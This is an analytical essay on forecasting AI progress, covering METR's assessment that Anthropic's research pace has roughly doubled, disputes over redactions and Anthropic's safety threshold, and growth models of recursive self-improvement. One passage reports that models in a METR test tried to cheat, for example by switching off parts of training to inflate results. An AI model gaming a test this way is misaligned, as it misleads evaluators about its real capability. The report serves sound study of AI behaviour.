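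Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it gives no growth rate. The nine-minute figure is Naam's reading of that chart. Still, two companies with different models and staff reached similar levels, so the gap is unlikely to come from a peculiarity in OpenAI's records.

Different human baselines may explain part of the gap. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates refer to such specialists, that alone could account for a factor of 10, leaving a factor of about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Google.

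### What a gap costs and what slower growth costs

Defenders of extrapolation can accept Naam's gap and still expect an early date. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a 20-month delay at four months per doubling. Naam himself says that exponential growth soon makes up even a 100-fold difference, so his case for a much later date depends on the growth rate. The table shows when the 80% horizon would reach a working year, starting from October 2026.

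| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling time | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (benchmark-based) | 4 months | Spring 2029 |
| 16 minutes (real tasks) | 4 months | Early 2031 |
| 16 minutes (real tasks) | 8 months | Spring 2035 |
| 16 minutes (real tasks) | 12 months | Late 2039 |

Adjusting the forecast for the gap in this way may count it twice. Forecasters who required a horizon of a year or more did so partly because they knew that benchmark tasks were easier than real ones. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected such a difference. If 2,000 hours on a benchmark corresponds to 60 hours of real work, then the real horizon only has to reach 60 hours. Getting there from 16 minutes takes the same eight doublings as the benchmark-based forecast, so the delay disappears. Whether 60 hours would be enough depends on how companies work. An AI that reliably completed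 any week-long task at OpenAI would do most of what its engineers do, but someone would still have to decide which tasks were worth a week of work.

Slower growth delays the forecast date whatever level is required. If the required level is 60hours, doubling every four months gives a date of spring 2029, and doubling every eight months gives the end of 2031. OpenAI's figures at 50% success fit the faster rate better, while Naam's at 80% fit a slower one. The 80% figures matter more for work that nobody checks, which includes much of what full RSI would require, but faulty tasks and small errors also distort them most.

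## Measuring whether AI already speeds up AI research

If AI now helps researchers much more than it did while a capability trend was forming, dates extrapolated from that trend will be too late. To test this, a forecaster first has to show that progress has sped up, which requires a capability scale, a baseline period and enough recent models to fit a new trend. Showing that AI caused the speedup is harder, because the forecaster has to estimate how fast a company would have progressed without AI, and there is no otherwise identical company working without it to compare against.

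### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

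METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and wrote a full report of roughly 100 pages. According to a passage of the report quoted by Mowshowitz, two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback, and METR believed they were the company's best informed on measuring acceleration. They could explain figures that an outsider might have misread, but their involvement made METR more dependent on the company it was assessing. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

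METR received benchmark scores for the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one of them in July, another in August to September and a third in September to October, so these three cover the months when a recent speed-up would be easiest to see.

Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by AECI, the company's internal capabilities index. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, the models gain about 26 points a year, which would previously have taken 23 months.

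The interval is wide because a company trains few leading models in a year. If a hypothetical company trained five, three months apart, and each score had a typical error of two points, that error alone would make the slope uncertain by about five points a year in either direction. Dividing five by 13.6 gives nearly 0.4, so a measured speed-up of 1.9 could really be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3. Differences in the models' size and training make the real uncertainty larger.

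The choice of data and method matters just as much.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

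METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku report because it includes newer models that the company has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 with all developers' models, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading.

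METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on evidence other than the index, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. Most of the project's staff shared it, though some disagreement remained. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints in German METR's reasons why the estimate could be wrong. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. It may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Success rates on OpenAI's and Google's own work are a reason to take the concern about checkable tasks seriously.

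METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their doubts were reasonable, because progress depends heavily on growing compute and new ideas get harder to find, so a large speed-up would need some other input to grow remarkably fast. Evaluators are less likely to have gone looking for a result they didn't expect. But nobody else can see some of the evidence that changed their minds.

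### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing: estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms.

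Outsiders can therefore see how the 1.9 was calculated, as a ratio of two slopes on an index, but not how METR estimated AI's contribution to it. They have no figures to test, for example, whether Anthropic simply bought better training data. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should for a question this important. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

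Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His second reason has some force, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research would spread the acceleration that worries METR. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as the growth in research staff or the share of progress that came from algorithms, which would help outsiders a great deal but be much less useful to a competitor.

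It is also unclear whether the missing evidence would raise or lower a reader's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. A company about to sell shares may want its progress to look fast, while a company with a safety policy tied to fast progress has a reason to make it look slow.

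Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement, under which Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools in October, on much the same terms as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

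### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation to AI, did not cause the speed-up. Training runs could have kept growing, but steady growth in compute gives a steady pace of progress, so compute could double that pace only if its growth rate changed.

That finding is about training, but researchers also use computing power to run experiments. In the model Cotra uses, where labour and experiments matter equally, raising experiment compute to four times its old trend would double the speed of software progress without any help from AI. METR's public summary does not rule out a smaller contribution from experiment compute.

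Xataka mentions hiring as another possible explanation, but in Cotra's model, doubling the overall pace by hiring alone takes nine times the labour if software supplies half of all progress. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained that much labour by hiring any number of people, since a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person.

Smaller increases can still add up, though. If staff and experiment compute were both 50% above their old trends, software progress would be 1.5 times as fast and overall progress 1.25 times as fast. That is a quarter of the increase needed for a doubling, slightly more than the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to causes other than AI.

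A company that has fallen behind can also speed up by copying what its rivals have shown to work. This would fit the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. But copying stops helping once the company has caught up, so it explains a burst of progress in late 2025 better than a fast pace that continues through the autumn of 2026.

The slow baseline is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the field as a whole sped up. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later, in February 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump and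 then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, the slow trend would cover about 11 of the 19 baseline months and the fast trend about 8. Progress at the fast rate since October 2025 would then be 1.4 to 1.6 times the baseline average, even if AI had contributed nothing new. The one-off jump falls within the baseline, so it would make the ratio smaller. This crude calculation suggests that the move to reasoning models could explain a good part of the measured speed-up. It could explain all of it only if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's interval.

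One exceptional model could also have raised the whole series. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, about five months of progress, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. If the old trend continued at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview added a one-time 5.8 points, the year's gain would be 19.4 points, 1.4 times the usual amount.

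This was a reasonable reading of the data in the spring of 2026. METR's time horizons also showed little sign of a new trend. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at a 50% success rate, though well within the margin of error, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%.

The later internal models are evidence against a single jump. A year at 1.9 times the old rate gains about 26 points, so the models after Mythos Preview must have added about six points more than the old trend and the jump together would give. Mowshowitz also thinks the case for one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate fails once the internal models are included. He could see that case when the chart had only the public models, though he had always been sceptical of it.

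These rival explanations are most plausible for late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part. For 2026, several of them would have to combine, and the more that are needed, the less likely it is that they all occurred at the same time.

### How much of the change AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and that its share has grown over time. The reasons for this guess are redacted, so outsiders can only ask whether AI makes researchers productive enough to have an effect that large.

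The table below uses Cotra's model for a rough check, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress and that experiment compute stays on its old trend. The lowest figure is a tentative guess from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which disputes Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain.

| Labour uplift | Origin of the figure | Software progress | Overall progress |
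|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for Mythos | 1.2 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 4 | Anthropic's claim for Mythos | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| About 6 | Staff reports on Claude Mythos 5 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| About 12 | Staff reports on the best internal model, October 2026 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

METR's conclusion would hold even if the staff reports were badly inflated. Halving the October figure from 12 to 6 lowers the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 1.7. But if the true uplift were still near Redwood Research's guess, AI would explain very little of a doubled pace.

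The conversion from uplift to overall progress is also uncertain. The table doesn't account for easy improvements being used up faster, which raises Cotra's own estimate of the uplift needed to double overall progress to about 10. Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 is enough. By his estimate, even the uplift Anthropic claimed for Mythos would have doubled progress. Anthropic said at the time that its overall speed-up was "well short of" twofold, so either the claimed uplift was too high or Kwa's conversion is too generous.

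### Evidence about researchers' productivity

The uplift therefore matters most, but the public evidence on it is poor. Randomised trials provide the best evidence because they assign AI use by chance, but the available trials tested older tools and studied people outside the leading AI companies.

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces their summary. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%.

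The measured slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like 80, so they overrated the tools by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overrate their tools by as much, their estimated 12-fold speedup is really 8-fold, which would still nearly double the overall pace in the table's model. Nobody knows whether people misjudge a large gain by the same factor as a small loss.

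In METR's early 2026 follow-up, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they expected it to help with most. The remaining tasks would make AI look less useful than it was. Finding a fair comparison group becomes harder as the tools improve.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research AI does, but not how much faster the research goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI devised and which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to assign its work to these levels. The share of work at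 AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

That is a large change in six months, but the gain in speed is modest. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% took people no time and the rest of the work stayed the same, all of it together would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain depends on how much AI helps with work at AL3, which the index doesn't measure. The levels also make progress look more sudden than it is, because a small improvement can move many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

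Counts of code measure progress less directly. Anthropic calls its engineers' eightfold increase in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Kwa lists several things that could inflate the increase. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also speed up the writing of low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. And researchers may write code because they enjoy it, even if it doesn't help their research.

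These discounts compound quickly. If the new code is twice as long as it needs to be, a factor of eight falls to four. If half of the remaining code is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the factor falls further, to 2.2.

The timing of the increase in code per engineer is more useful evidence than its size. Anthropic reports that the figure was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Hiring would not produce that pattern, because the figure is per engineer. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure, because it could be 80% whether the company was producing twice as much useful software as before or the same amount.

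Infobae reports that METR considers the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into the informal Slack polls behind it and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The question is also harder to answer than it seems. In its version, Redwood Research asks whether a company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking.

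Someone answering a quick poll may answer a much easier question, such as how long today's output would have taken by hand. A researcher who used to make one chart a day and now makes ten could honestly answer "ten times". But if she looks closely at only two of the ten, her research has sped up by far less than that.

### Agents working without people

Tests of agents working alone show what AI can contribute when nobody chooses its direction or corrects its mistakes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

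Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and the original authors may judge work on their own questions severely. Still, the agents could carry out a study, but people who knew the subject did not accept the results. Anthropic reports the same pattern from inside the company.

METR's expenditure-horizon test supports the same conclusion. The highest horizon was $3,300, far below the estimated $250,000 of human effort in the whole contest. The Decoder reports that one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 earned praise, while most of the other changes only adjusted parameters. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of training just before the end, which improved the test result but would have been useless in practice. METR did not include the newest models, so the results apply to agents from before the late summer of 2026.

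These failures are consistent with the assessment of Anthropic, where interviewees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". An AI assistant can double a company's pace while failing at independent research, if people quickly notice and discard its bad work. A doubled pace is therefore weak evidence that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun.

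### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches about twice its earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. Over 2026, the company became steadily less confident in its statements about that threshold.

In May, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that its argument left out the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR also noted that the report relied heavily on material the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research skill and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

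Anthropic said in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording did not convey that possibility.

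METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so "not yet" made it sound settled that the speed-up hadn't reached two, when the question was nearly even.

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

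Anthropic had changed its own position by then. In the first days of November, the company said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

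Her case is strong on the cause, because under the policy AI need only be a plausible explanation, and METR thinks it is the main one. The index doesn't settle the question of pace. If the errors around 1.9 are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, METR's interval implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. That calculation accounts only for statistical error, not for the doubts about the baseline, which mostly favour a lower figure.

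METR's baseline also doesn't quite match the one in Anthropic's policy, which is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR uses an average that runs until October 2025, when Claude was already writing and running code for Anthropic's engineers. The speed-up under the policy's definition is smaller than 1.9 if progress was faster during some earlier period, and larger if AI had already raised the pace in 2025.

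Cotra is probably still right. By her paraphrase of the policy, the threshold applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* doubled progress, and a company that tells investors it may imminently get there is close to saying that it expects to. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. That analysis can settle the dispute only if it identifies the earlier period that Anthropic counts as its fastest and gives the rate of progress then.

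## Turning a measured speed-up into a date

The dates from capability trends are based on the assumption that AI has no effect on how fast AI improves. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, contradicts that assumption. To get a date from such a speed-up, a forecaster needs a model of how better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI.

### The feedback equation

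The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Its main quantity is software efficiency, A, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. By one measure, the computing power that it takes to match the early language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. The model says that

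dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β).

With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as A rises, so a company must keep hiring to maintain its pace. Growth stays steady when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

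Now let AI do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, growth speeds up even if the company buys no chips and hires nobody, because each improvement adds more labour than it takes to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If r is below 1, the AI researchers still help, but progress slows down.

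Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 46 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 47 months | No limit |

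At r = 2 the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds a year. The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, and β affects how abruptly it does. If r stays at 2 but β is 0.5, the limit on the total rises from 12 months to about 20.

The limit is a product of the equation, since software can't become infinitely efficient in 12 months or any other period. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a routine that already runs at half its theoretical best, so its efficiency can only double. The calculation is useful for the first few doublings, where the choice of r makes much less difference. A 32-fold gain takes 23 months at r = 1.2 and 30 months at r = 1, although only the first series has a limit.

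The equation also assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the generation time, the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop. Growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it can still be faster than exponential if this doesn't happen.

In the example with r = 2, suppose the AI researchers improve only every three months, when the company finishes training a new model. Efficiency has risen 3.7-fold after 12 months, when the original equation gives infinity, and about 3,200-fold after 24 months. The delay removes the infinity and postpones the explosion by some months, but doesn't prevent it.

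### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One 2024 study found that software efficiency was tripling each year, and they take research effort to be tripling too, so r is about 1, which is the dividing line. But they list several other estimates of software progress, and some studies suggest that staff numbers only doubled each year. The values of r in this table follow from those figures.

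| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times (all methods) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The lowest value means a steady slowdown, and the highest means a runaway within eight months in the example above. The highest value is somewhat suspect because it may include gains that companies bought. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, some of the tenfold gain came from spending on data, and AI researchers wouldn't reproduce that part just by thinking harder.

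These figures also count people and experiments together as research effort. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, adding labour has only half the effect, so every r in the table halves and only the tenfold estimate stays above 1. But better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. If doubling efficiency quadrupled their useful work instead of doubling it, that would cancel the halving.

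According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, even though progress has accelerated. This evidence shows that β is above zero, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't rule out an explosion, because runaway growth is still possible if λ is larger than β.

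### Whether experiments limit the speed-up

Computing power for experiments is the most important thing missing from the simple equation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models. If a million AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, they may achieve little more than a thousand would.

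How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose the two count equally at first, and labour then grows while experiment compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case that Cotra uses, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research effort, and there is no upper limit. Unlimited labour gives at most eight times the effort if the elasticity is 0.75, and at most twice the effort if it is 0.5.

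In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham's team, which includes both of them, now calls those findings inconclusive. The data are sparse, and it isn't clear whether larger models also need larger experiments.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some evidence against the tightest limit, a maximum speed-up of 2 for an elasticity of 0.5. If software supplies half of all progress, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 means that software progress is about 2.4 times as fast. This exceeds the limit, provided that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion because progress doubled while the growth of training compute didn't speed up. But he finds it more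 plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. He also learned little from METR about later limits. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident.

Davidson wrote on 12 November that METR's result "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but on 18 November he wrote only that it "counts against" the most extreme one. The later wording is better, because faster hiring or more experiment compute could have contributed to the speed-up.

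Another bottleneck is that some methods help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that software progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. In an extreme case, an automated laboratory might invent better training methods but gain nothing from them until it had much more computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the finding. Companies have been scaling up their computing power for years, so their researchers had a strong reason to look for methods that work at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for other methods, but nobody knows how many exist.

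A cap on AI progress at several times today's pace would matter much more after SAR than before it. If SAR is only a few years of ordinary progress away, capped progress would still be fast enough to reach it early. The cap would then slow progress from SAR to anything far more capable.

### Training time, data and tasks that resist automation

Data may limit the loop even if computing power doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of the text used in initial training is probably a one-time gain. Later training uses exercises and simulated environments, which companies can keep producing and AI may help to design. Another study they cite found that most software progress comes from learning more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. It is hard to tell how much data will limit the loop because almost nobody publishes what the companies spend on it.

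Some parts of model development are also much easier to automate than others. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Improving that process further would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work whose results are easy to check, like making a finished model run faster. New network designs take longer to judge, so AI may improve them later.

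This has the same effect as Amdahl's law, and it makes a short burst of acceleration a poor guide to the next few years. A forecaster who measured progress during the burst would correctly find a strong feedback loop in that period.

Money has the opposite effect, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and three co-authors, finds that this economic loop and the technological one reinforce each other and can together offset diminishing returns. The economic loop is slower, though, because companies have to raise money and build data centres. Local resistance can also delay it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

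### The AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to combine these effects is a simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate calculations behind the group's earlier scenario with one model that runs from today's AI to superintelligence. It works roughly as follows:

1. Training compute and software efficiency grow, and together they raise effective compute.
2. More effective compute makes AI better at coding, until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder (AC).
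3. It also improves AI's research taste, so that each experiment teaches the company more.
4. Better coding and better taste speed up software progress, which raises effective compute again.

The forecasters give each uncertain input a range of values and run the model many times with different combinations. This produces a spread of dates instead of a single date.

The weakest part of the original version was that it set the level for AC by METR's time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one input, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could alone move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the gain in researchers' productivity is a better guide because forecasters can estimate it more directly. Its own model leaves out the separate effect of research taste.

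In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added their productivity and revenue methods and began to simulate the training of each leading model, because a software improvement helps only once a company has trained a model with it. Simulating the training made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast.

Their simple version of the productivity method uses three of Kokotajlo's central estimates: AI made coding twice as fast, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and AC corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. If AI already made coding four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date would be September 2027.

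The doubling time also relied a good deal on judgement. In staff surveys, the coding speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

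### The methods of November 2026

After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | Assumption | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps improving at its recent rate until its taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's estimates of their own productivity gain keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Work at Anthropic keeps moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
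| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point raises productivity by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only runs that match METR's findings count | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty in its inputs. It makes the most conservative assumption about feedback, that the recent pace continues but doesn't increase. It still gives an early date because the recent pace is about twice the old one. The methods based on labour uplift and automation levels also leave out any further speed-up from automation. Self-reported uplift may be too high, but uplift may also grow faster than an exponential curve.

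In the filtering method, the forecasters keep the inputs of the full model, discard every run in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress in November 2026 doesn't match the 1.7-fold acceleration, and base the forecast on the remaining runs. This gives an earlier date than the research-taste method because AI in these runs usually has better research taste already, and because the runs allow progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the work. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 moves the dates later, because it removes runs in which the acceleration was rising faster.

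The February date is the least convincing in the table. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached 1.7 by November. When an observation is that unlikely, the structure of the model may be wrong, and keeping only the runs that fit doesn't fix it. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher in September. Direct evidence suggests weaker taste, since Claude models seldom beat Anthropic's researchers where the researchers had already chosen well. Fast coding may explain more of the speed-up than the filtered runs imply, and if so, SAR is further away.

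The other methods give similar dates, but these dates only weakly support each other because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data.

### The extrapolations by Cotra and Davidson

Cotra gets from METR's finding to a date in fewer steps. If researchers are now about ten times as productive, as she estimates, they do roughly a year's work in a little over a month. Better models will raise that figure, which will bring still better models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

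The date depends on how fast the speed-up compounds. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 12 months, however many are added. If each takes only 10% less time than the one before, five years' worth takes about 25 months. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average slope since October 2025. A company moving at a constant 1.9 times its old pace would produce the same average, so the figure doesn't show whether the speed-up is compounding.

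A second measurement helps only a little. Suppose the speed-up due to AI really was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If the whole figure grows by the same factor every six months, it reaches 3.4 in November 2027. If only the part above 1 grows by a constant factor, the figure reaches 9.6 by then. Both curves fit the two measurements. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress himself, makes the general point that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

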